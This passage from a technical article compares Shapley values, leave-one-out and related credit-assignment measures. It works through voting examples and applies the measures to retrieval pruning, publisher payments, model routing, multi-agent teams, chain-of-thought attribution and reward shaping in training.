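where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the component. If no such changes exist, the degree is 0.

In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. The Shapley value divides the outcome equally, giving each voter 1/11. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the winner, and the five losing voters have a degree of 0.

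In an ablation experiment, k is the smallest number of other components the experimenter must remove to make the component necessary for a right answer.

| A right answer takes | Banzhaf index | Degree of responsibility | Sum of the three degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Any two of the three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| All three | 1/4 | 1 | 3 |

The degree of responsibility is different in all three systems, unlike the Banzhaf index. Duplicates also affect it less than they affect the Shapley value. With a reader C and nine copies of a document, C has a degree of 1 and each copy has a degree of 1/9. Their Shapley values are 9/10 and 1/90. C's degree stays at 1 however many copies there are.

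In the beetle example, the temperature has a degree of 1, each mutation has 1/2 and an unrelated gene has 0. Like leave-one-out, this measure ranks the temperature first, but it also ranks the mutations above the unrelated gene. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) notes that the measure has been shown to match qualitatively how people allocate responsibility.

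The drawback is that the degrees do not add up to the outcome. They total 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and 6 in the 6–5 vote, so a degree of 1/6 does not mean a voter produced a sixth of the result. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it is always between 0 and 1.

The measure also depends only on the smallest set of changes, not on how many sets would work. Suppose an answer is right if A is present or if B and C are both present. Removing B makes A necessary, and removing A makes both B and C necessary, so all three have a degree of 1/2. The Shapley values for A, B and C are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the Banzhaf indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Both are higher for A because it works alone.

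Chockler and Halpern's full definition can also distinguish a main component from its backup. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If a causal model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree is still 1/2 but Billy's is 0. To count as a cause, Billy's throw would have to break the bottle when Suzy does not throw, even if intermediate events are held as they actually occurred. His throw fails this test because his rock did not hit the bottle.

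Gong and colleagues' example of a main component q and a backup b has the same structure. The score is 1 when either or both are present and 0 when neither is, so no measure that uses only these scores and treats the components equally can show which one produced the output. An experimenter who also records what each component contributed in the intact run can assign q a degree of 1/2 and b a degree of 0.

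### Minimal sufficient sets

A minimal sufficient set is a set of components that is enough for the outcome but would not be if any member were missing. For the reader C and documents A and B, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. In a voting game, a component has a Shapley value above zero exactly when it belongs to at least one such set. If adding A to a coalition turns the answer from wrong to right, the enlarged coalition contains a minimal sufficient set, which must include A because the coalition was not sufficient without it.

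In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) study databases, where the components are facts and the outcome is whether a query has a given answer. They argue that only two of the four Shapley axioms are clearly desirable for such outcomes, and that the Shapley values are hard to interpret and often hard to compute. They propose scoring each fact by adding up weights for the minimal sufficient sets that contain it, where each weight depends on the set's size.

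If each minimal sufficient set has a weight of 1 divided by its size, A and B each get 1/2 and C gets 1. These are the Shapley values of a score that counts the minimal sufficient sets present, AC + BC, without the correction term −ABC. With nine copies of a document, each copy still gets 1/2, but C gets 9/2, and the credits add up to the number of ways to get the answer. Adding copies therefore increases the credit of the components they work with, without reducing the credit each copy gets.

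### The dispute over Boolean classifiers

When the score is an average instead of a single yes-or-no result, a component can get credit without belonging to any minimal sufficient set. This fact underlies a dispute about Boolean classifiers, which take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output. To calculate Shapley values for such features, researchers usually define v(S) as the model's expected output when the features in S keep their current values and the others vary at random.

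Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared Shapley values with minimal explanations. A minimal explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the current output, whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. The paper calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva searched small functions and found cases in which irrelevant features had larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

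Their later paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), gives an example with four features. The output is 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of features 1, 2 and 3 are 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 1, the output is 0. Fixing features 1, 2 and 3 at 1 guarantees this output, whatever the value of feature 4. If any of the three is free to change while the others stay at 1, the output can become 1. The only minimal explanation is therefore {1, 2, 3}, and feature 4 is irrelevant.

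The expected output depends on how many of the first three features are fixed at 1 and on whether feature 4 is fixed as well.

| Number of features 1–3 fixed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output, feature 4 free | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Expected output, feature 4 fixed at 1 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Change from fixing feature 4 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Feature 4's Shapley value is the average of the bottom row, 11/64 or about 0.17. The other three features have values of about −0.12 each, so feature 4 ranks first by absolute size even though it is irrelevant.

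A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of 0. In another of their examples, the output copies feature 1 if feature 3 is 0, and feature 2 if feature 3 is 1. When all three features are 1, the minimal explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so feature 3 is relevant. Fixing feature 3 lowers the expected output by 1/4 if only feature 1 is already fixed, raises it by 1/4 if only feature 2 is already fixed, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. These effects cancel, so its Shapley value is 0.

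Huang and Marques-Silva prove that an irrelevant feature can rank first for any number of features from four up. They do not show how common this is. For the weaker problem, where an irrelevant feature has any non-zero value, they show that it occurs in at least 249 of the 65,536 functions of four features, though they call their bounds loose.

The Shapley values in these examples are correct for the score. Fixing feature 4 at 1 doubles the expected output unless the other three features are all fixed. Feature 4 may therefore deserve credit in an explanation of what changes the average prediction, but it should get none in an explanation of what guarantees this particular output.

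### Replacing the expected output

The critics later reached a similar conclusion. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the problem to the expected-output score, not to the Shapley value itself. Its example is a model that outputs 1 whenever its first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −1/2 or 3/2, depending on the second feature. If both features are 1, the first guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is 0 and the second feature's is 1/4. These values depend on the model's outputs when the first feature is 0, so changing those outputs would change the credit without affecting what guarantees the current prediction.

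They propose a different score, which is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the current prediction and 0 otherwise. This score turns the explanation into a voting game, and a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the four-feature example, features 1, 2 and 3 get 1/3 each and feature 4 gets 0. In the three-feature example, feature 2 gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each, the same values as for the reader C and its two documents. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also uses the Banzhaf index with explanations of this kind.

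The new score is harder to compute. For some classifiers whose Shapley values can be computed quickly with the expected-output score, computing them with the new score is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in all cases. Létoffé and colleagues also tried a score that is easier to compute, the probability that the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees from their earlier criticism, the standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, while SHAP with this score never did. But for a yes-or-no classifier, this score equals either the expected output or 1 minus it, so it does not fix the four-feature example.

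*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduced nuSHAP, a tool that makes the new score practical. It samples random orders of the features and checks a set of features against a sample of cases instead of every possible input. The set counts as sufficient if every case in the sample that matches the current input on those features has the same prediction.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compare the top features in nuSHAP's and SHAP's rankings on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree with four features, 0.05 for a model with 85 features and 0.00 for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. On the images, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281.

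The low agreement shows that the choice of score matters, but it doesn't show which ranking is better. Checking against a sample also weakens the guarantee. If no other case in the sample matches the input on a set of features, that set automatically counts as sufficient, even if the model would give a different output on an untested input with the same values for those features. This is more likely with hundreds of features. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) nevertheless presents nuSHAP as the correction to SHAP and calls rigorous explanation with the original tool a myth.

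Ablation experiments avoid the problem if they score each coalition as either right or wrong and the score is monotone. Replacing a removed component with zero or a fixed average gives a right-or-wrong score. Resampling averages the results over many borrowed values, so a component can again get credit without belonging to any set that guarantees a right answer. The experimenter could instead count a coalition as right only if every borrowed value tested gives a right answer, but this stricter score may give no credit to a component that usually helps.

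### Small credits and sharp thresholds

Shapley values for right-or-wrong outcomes also give information about how a system fails. Suppose the answer is wrong with no components and right with all of them, and an experimenter keeps each component independently with probability p. If no component has a large Shapley value, the chance of a right answer must rise from near 0 to near 1 over a short range of p. As the experimenter removes more components at random, the answer therefore tends to stay right for a while and then abruptly become wrong.

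Gil Kalai had proved an earlier version for sequences of ever larger voting games that are right about half the time at p = 1/2. The range shrinks to nothing exactly when the largest Shapley value does. Kalai and Lifshitz give a bound for a single game. If every Shapley value is at most t, the range of p over which the chance of a right answer rises from ε to 1 − ε has length at most

C × log(1/ε) / log(1/t)

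where C is a constant that does not depend on the game.

The slope of the chance of a right answer at p is the sum of all the components' values of I(p) (Russo's lemma). Kalai and Lifshitz prove that if the chance rises slowly over a long range of p, there is a limited group of components such that, at every p in that range, at least one member has a substantial I(p). A component's Shapley value is the average of its I(p) over all p, so at least one member of the group must have a substantial Shapley value.

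In a majority vote among 101 components, each has a Shapley value of 1/101, and the chance of a right answer rises from 10% to 90% as p, the chance of keeping each component, goes from about 0.44 to 0.56. By contrast, when a reader C has a very large number of copies of a document, C gets almost all the credit, and the chance of a right answer is close to p for most values of p. It therefore falls steadily as the experimenter removes more components.

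The theorem requires a monotone right-or-wrong score, and components must be removed independently, each with the same probability. It is of limited use for predicting how a particular network will behave, because Kalai and Lifshitz do not give a value for C and the bound shrinks slowly. Reducing the largest Shapley value from 0.01 to 0.0001 only halves the bound. Kalai and Lifshitz show that the bound cannot be improved in general with a game in which the components form many small teams and any one complete team is enough. Each of the n components has a Shapley value of 1/n, but the range shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n.

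The theorem also does not give the value of p at which the drop occurs. If any one of 100 components is enough, the chance of a right answer falls from 90% to 10% as p falls from 2.3% to 0.1%. If the answer needs all 100, the same drop occurs as p falls from 99.9% to 97.7%. Every component has a Shapley value of 0.01 in both systems, even though the first can lose 99 components and still give a right answer, while the second cannot lose any.

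The theorem also applies to one question at a time. If different questions have thresholds at different values of p, accuracy over the whole set can decline gradually even though each answer fails abruptly. Inception-v3's collapse under random removal looks like a sharp threshold, but the theorem may not strictly apply, because any harmful filters would make the score non-monotone.

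## Results on documents, models, agents and reasoning steps

### Pruning retrieved sentences

A system that looks up documents before it answers often retrieves far more text than it needs. It can save computation by scoring each sentence and passing only the best ones to the language model. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests both leave-one-out and Shapley values for scoring the sentences. A small neural network computes v(S) by predicting how useful the sentences in S are for the question. v(S) is therefore continuous, and it is computed without the language model that will write the answer.

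Chen, Hou and colleagues trained the network to give higher Shapley values to the sentences that people had marked as supporting the right answer. On the same trained network, leave-one-out did about as well as the Shapley value, even though the training should have favoured the Shapley value because it did not reward good leave-one-out values. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, a supporting sentence ranked above an unsupporting one 78.4% of the time with Shapley values and 77.9% with leave-one-out. On MS MARCO, a set of search queries, the figure was 77.3% for both methods. Leave-one-out took about half as long to run.

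Another test hid five relevant sentences in a longer text and kept only the top-ranked 10%, 20% or 30% of sentences. Leave-one-out kept all five in 68.5% of cases on average. Shapley values did so in 65.5% with 50 random orders, the default, and in 68.8% with 1,000. Chen, Hou and colleagues attribute leave-one-out's good results to its lack of sampling error. For ten sentences and a score between 0 and 1, their error bound guarantees Shapley values estimated from 50 orders only to within about 0.49 at 95% confidence.

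These benchmarks probably contain few duplicated sentences. Chen, Hou and colleagues built an example to show the effect of duplicates. It has ten sentences and a question about the current standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it.

| Content of the sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| An old manual gives the dose as 5 mg | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| The dose is now 8 mg | 0 | 0.7 |
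| The 8 mg dose is in force | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gu Ning issued the update | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gu Ning issued the 8 mg adjustment | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| The 5 mg rule no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Four unrelated sentences | 0, −0.1, 0, 0 | 0, −0.1, 0, 0 |

If the system keeps the five sentences with the highest Shapley values, it keeps exactly the five useful ones. If it uses leave-one-out instead, it first picks the sentence about the 5 mg rule and one about the 8 mg dose. Five sentences then tie at 0 for the other three places, and only one of them names the issuer, Gu Ning. If the system breaks ties at random, it loses that name 40% of the time.

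But if the system keeps only the three sentences ranked highest by Shapley value, it selects the one about the 5 mg rule and both about the 8 mg dose, so the issuer's name is always lost. Both duplicates have high values, but the second adds little once the first is included. Repeating leave-one-out and measuring again after every removal suits this job better, because the value of one copy should rise when the other is gone. A single constructed example can't show how often duplicates cause trouble in real retrieval.

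### Crediting single words in a document

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a right-or-wrong score to find which tokens in a document support a particular token in the answer, such as a year. The method stores a numerical representation of the text just before each document token. It then finds the stored entries that best match the text just before the answer token, and these entries vote on what comes next. A coalition of document tokens scores 1 if its vote produces the token the language model wrote, and 0 otherwise. Because the voting rule is known, exact Shapley values can be calculated without sampling.

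In the simplest version, only the best-matching entry present votes. Suppose the answer contains "1987", and the three best matches in the document are "1987", "1985" and another "1987", in that order. The vote is right if the first entry is present, or if the third is present and the second is not. The Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The leave-one-out values are 1, 0 and 0, which miss both the second supporting date and the conflicting one.

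Xiao and colleagues report accuracy 11% to 23% higher than that of earlier attribution methods on two benchmarks, which is useful for checking an answer against its sources. But the values explain the vote, and the language model may have produced "1987" another way, such as from memory.

### Paying publishers

Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, propose a way for AI companies to pay publishers for the news their systems use. They would split articles into single facts and comments, and record which publishers carried each one and when. For every fact in an answer, a coalition of publishers scores 1 if any member reported it. The Shapley value then divides the payment for that fact equally among all the publishers that carried it.

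Mobius and colleagues compare this equal split with two other rules. One pays only the first publisher of each fact. The other treats an answer as worthless unless every fact in it is available, and pays publishers for completing the set. Suppose an answer uses two facts. Publisher A reported one of them first, B reported it later, and only C reported the other.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
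| Equal split of each fact | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| First publisher of each fact | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Complete answers only | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Leave-one-out, facts counted separately | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out, complete answers only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are all Shapley values, but they differ because they use different scores, so the axioms don't determine which publisher deserves the money. The third row has the same values as the example of the component that reads two interchangeable documents, with C in the reader's place.

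Mobius and colleagues tested the rules on answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between Iran and the United States. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each cited fact or comment. Established publishers with large newsrooms would get 42% of the money under the equal split and 46% to 50% under the first-publisher rule, depending on how the system treats missing publication times. Only 27% of the cited items had a single publisher, so leave-one-out would pay out about a quarter of the money.

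The differences nearly vanished when Mobius and colleagues considered only the articles that the search had retrieved for each query. By that count, 86% of cited items had a single publisher, and the rules' results were within a percentage point of one another. Ablation of retrieved documents has the same limitation, because it can't detect a substitute that the search didn't retrieve.

The equal split also inherits the Shapley value's sensitivity to copies. If two publishers carry a fact, each gets half the credit, but if one also publishes it on a second website that counts separately, its share rises to two thirds. Mobius and colleagues themselves point out that under the all-or-nothing rule, a publisher can become indispensable by wording a common fact so oddly that the system fails to match it with other reports.

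### Eighteen models on coding problems

*Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (Armstrong, 2026) calculates exact Shapley values for 18 language models on 880 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. A coalition scores 1 on a problem if any member solved it and 0 otherwise, so if k models solved it, each of them gets 1/k. A model's overall value is its average over the 880 problems.

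The resulting ranking was almost the same as a ranking by pass rate, with a Kendall correlation of 0.980. This measure compares two rankings pair by pair and is 1 when they are identical. The 18 models form 153 pairs, and the two rankings differed on no more than a couple of them.

This is unsurprising, because both measures add up credit over the problems a model solved. Pass rate gives 1 for each solved problem, while the Shapley value gives 1/k. Pass rate is also the add-one-in value for this score, since it is what a model achieves alone. The rankings can disagree only if a model with fewer solutions solved rarer problems. If every model solved everything weaker models solved, the rankings would be identical. The correlation of 0.980 suggests that these models come close to that pattern.

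Leave-one-out would give very different values, because a model would get credit only for problems that no other model solved. A model that solved 80% of the problems could have a value of zero. The six strongest models had pass rates between 69.9% and 80.0%, which means they produced at least 3,779 right answers in total, so at least 580 of the 880 problems must have had two or more solvers. Leave-one-out gives every model zero on those problems, so the 18 models' values can add up to at most 0.34.

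A leave-one-out value of zero is the right answer for someone deciding whether to drop one model and keep the other 17. The pass rate is the right measure for choosing a single model, and the Shapley value suits purposes such as dividing a payment among the models. All of this assumes that the user can recognise a correct program when at least one model writes one, because the score counts a problem as solved no matter how many wrong programs come with it.

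Armstrong drops that assumption in the other experiment. Five models acted as drivers, each choosing one of the available models to answer a question. Armstrong ran each driver with all 31 non-empty subsets of a pool of five models and graded the answers. On LiveCodeBench, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the driver, the Shapley values ranged from 0.34 for gpt-oss-120b to −0.09 for Qwen3-32B. Adding a model can lower accuracy because the driver may choose it over a better one.

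The drivers also strongly favoured certain models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for example, sent every question from the benchmark BigCodeBench to the same model. The other four models then have leave-one-out values of 0, however capable they are, as long as removing one of them doesn't change the driver's choice. The Shapley value also includes results from smaller menus, which show how well each of the four would do if the favourite were unavailable.

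### A team of three agents

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compares leave-one-out and Shapley values on teams of three agents that answer medical questions from the benchmark HealthBench. A language model marks each answer against a checklist. Each item is worth a set number of points, and some items are penalties, so the total is a weighted sum of yes-or-no scores. In a sample of 206 checklist items, three runs of the same marking disagreed on 22% of items for at least one coalition (subset of agents), so the main comparison leaves out items with such disagreements.

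Over 50 questions, the leave-one-out ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.575 with the ranking by exact Shapley values. The differences between the two sets of credits added up to 15.1 points per question on average. In one case, the three agents' Shapley values were 3, 11 and 0, and their leave-one-out values were 0, 8 and 0. These values suggest that the first agent is redundant with the second, although the paper presents the case as a failure of leave-one-out even without redundancy. If the third agent adds nothing to any coalition, the second agent alone earns all 14 points and the first alone earns 6, so the second can supply everything the first contributes.

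The paper also calculates an extreme case where three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each has a Shapley value of 14/3, by the rule for interchangeable components, and a leave-one-out value of 0. This calculation is separate from the paper's test with clones, which gives each of the three agents in the medical team an identical copy and adds the credits of the two copies.

Adding up the copies' credits is fair here. In a random order of the six agents, only the first copy of each agent to arrive can change the score. Since every agent appears twice, these first arrivals are equally likely to come in any order, just as in the original team. Each pair's combined Shapley value is the original agent's value, so each copy gets half. If the three identical agents from the calculation were each duplicated, each of the six would get 7/3 and each pair 14/3. Copying only one agent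 would not preserve the totals, as the example with nine copies of a document showed.

The clone test also seems to be a calculation. The number of runs listed for exact Shapley values is seven, which is correct for a team of three, but six agents have 63 non-empty coalitions. With clones, leave-one-out gives every agent 0 by definition, and its average error is 21.2 points. Without clones, the error was 15.1 points, only 29% lower. So even on the original team, leave-one-out was not much closer to the Shapley values than giving every agent zero.

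### Reading credit from a transcript

*Semantic Cooperative Games* also proposes a way to estimate Shapley values from a single run. A language model identifies which agents' statements in the transcript support each checklist item and writes this as a logical formula, such as "A and B together, or C alone". The Shapley values follow from the formula. On the medical questions, the estimates had a correlation of 0.814 with the exact Shapley values and an average error of 6.6 points, at a seventh of the cost.

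The method can miss substitutes. In one case, agents A and B both identified a skin disease, but the analysis gave A all the credit because B stated the diagnosis as certain and the checklist required it to be given as a possibility. A transcript also can't show what an agent would have done if another had been absent, so a backup that acts only after a failure, as in self-repair inside networks, would get no credit.

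Another experiment in the paper compares removing an agent with corrupting it. Five agents handled medical safety questions, and one of them assessed risk. The experimenters measured how many points the team lost when they removed each agent in turn, and how many it lost when they made each one hallucinate badly. The risk assessor accounted for 5% of the losses from removal and 35% of the losses from hallucination. A later agent could probably reconstruct a missing assessment but tended to rely on a false one. An agent with a leave-one-out value near zero can therefore still do harm when it makes mistakes.

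### Numbers in a chain of thought

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (2023), a forum post about experiments on GPT-4 and older models, was an early attempt to credit parts of this text. The first experiment used school mathematics problems that the model had solved. It changed one number in the reasoning by up to 3, deleted everything after that number, and let the model continue. If the model had relied on the written number, the mistake should nearly always have led to a wrong answer. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time, and GPT-3.5 33% of the time.

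The experiment used 100 problems, of which GPT-4 had solved 88, so the 68% figure has a standard error of about 5 points. The figure was still 65% on problems that GPT-4 could solve only by writing out its reasoning. One commenter suggested that the model may treat the changed number as a typo and continue with the number it would have written. Another pointed out that copying a number takes little computation, so a model can easily recover from a copying mistake.

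The post then used Shapley values because changing one number at a time can hide that number's influence. If a model's output is the most common value among three places in the text, any two of the three are enough to determine it, so leave-one-out gives each place 0, while the Shapley value gives each 1/3.

For the Shapley values, the components were the numbers in the reasoning, and the experimenter removed them by replacing their digits with underscores. The score was the log-probability of each later number, which is continuous. Credit was more spread out in more capable models. In the oldest model tested, text-davinci-001, it was as spread out as an equal split among 2.2 numbers, compared with 2.6 for GPT-3.5 and 3.1 for GPT-4.

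That result comes from a single example text. The experimenter also set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, which hides any number that lowered the probability. According to the post, underscores are unusual input, and the values may not match the flow of information inside the model. The models are old, so the figures may not hold for current models trained specifically to reason.

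A commenter raised a more basic objection, that the Shapley value lets components join in any order while the order of words in a text matters. The objection is weaker than it looks because the random orders are only used to average over coalitions. Each number that is present stays in its original place in the text, so every coalition has a definite score.

The order of the steps affects what the credit means. Suppose the model writes "23" in one step, copies it in the next, and could use either when it writes the answer. The Shapley value gives each step 1/2. An experimenter who thinks the copy deserves no credit can use the asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues to give it all to the original. A bigger problem arises if the model regenerates the second step after the first is removed. The second step is then no longer the same component, so comparing coalitions that contain it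 makes less sense.

### Rewarding duplicate solutions in training

Developers also train models to reason by having them attempt a problem several times and rewarding the right answers. If every right answer gets the same reward, the model tends to converge on one approach. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, instead reward each solution for what it adds to the group's score. The components are eight attempts at the same problem. The score is continuous, but only attempts with the right answer count towards it. It grows faster when the right solutions differ from one another.

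A small language model converts each solution into a vector, and two solutions count as identical if their vectors are the same. For m identical right solutions,

v = log(1 + ηm)

where η is a positive constant. By symmetry, each solution's Shapley value is an equal share of this:

Shapley value = log(1 + ηm) / m

Removing one solution leaves m − 1 of them, so

Leave-one-out = log(1 + ηm) − log(1 + η(m − 1))

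The table gives the credit for each solution when η is 1.

| Identical right solutions | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out value of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Leave-one-out values never reach zero with this score, because another copy always adds a little. But they add up to less than the group's joint score. For eight identical solutions, the joint score is 2.20 and the leave-one-out values add up to 0.94.

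Chen, Liang and colleagues then rescale the credits so that they add up to the number of right answers. Suppose there are three right solutions, two identical and one completely different. With η at 1, Shapley values give rewards of 0.92, 0.92 and 1.16. Rescaling the leave-one-out values in the same way would give 0.81, 0.81 and 1.38. Leave-one-out therefore pushes the model harder towards unusual solutions, so one might expect it to produce more variety.

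Chen, Liang and colleagues trained one model with each kind of credit, keeping the rest of the method the same, and the model trained with Shapley values scored higher on all three measures. It was right 49.0% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 48.2% for leave-one-out. Its chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts was 66.5%, compared with 64.1%. A language model also rated its solutions as more varied, by 2.58 to 2.17.

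They attribute the result to leave-one-out undervaluing good approaches that several attempts share. However, the differences are small, and they report no margins of error. Letting wrong answers count towards variety did much more damage, lowering single-attempt accuracy to 43.6%. The method added little training time, with each step taking 321 seconds instead of 317. Scoring a coalition takes only some arithmetic on the vectors, so the exact calculation is practical for eight attempts.

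### Usefulness and agreement

The comparison on medical questions treats exact Shapley values as the ground truth, but its two measures, correlation and error, are symmetric. If leave-one-out had been the ground truth, the Shapley value would have had the same correlation of 0.575 and the same error of 15.1 points. The figures therefore show how far apart the methods are, but can't show which is right. The transcript method's correlation of 0.814 is good evidence that it approximates Shapley values with little computation, but someone who wants to know which agent the team can do without still has no reason to use Shapley values.

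Pruning and training can test both methods against an independent standard. For pruning, Chen, Hou and colleagues used human labels, but these were an imperfect guide to usefulness. On MuSiQue, another set of questions that need several facts, their Shapley ranking agreed with the labels better than any rival. Yet when GPT-5.4 answered from the half of the text that the ranking kept, it was right on at most 44.1% of questions, compared with 46.3% for the pruning tool Provence. On HotpotQA, Provence agreed better with the labels, but the Shapley ranking led to more right answers, 77.4% against 75.6%. They attribute the MuSiQue result to its labels, which mark whole paragraphs as relevant when only a sentence or two may be.

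These experiments compared leave-one-out with the Shapley value on labels and on finding hidden sentences, so they don't show how the choice of method affects the final answers. A more direct test would add duplicated evidence to retrieved documents, prune them to the same length with each method, and count the right answers. It should also include repeated leave-one-out, since a single round is known to fail on duplicates. The training experiment is closer to this, because it measures how well models trained with each kind of credit solve problems. In that experiment, the Shapley value's advantage on a single attempt was less than one percentage point.
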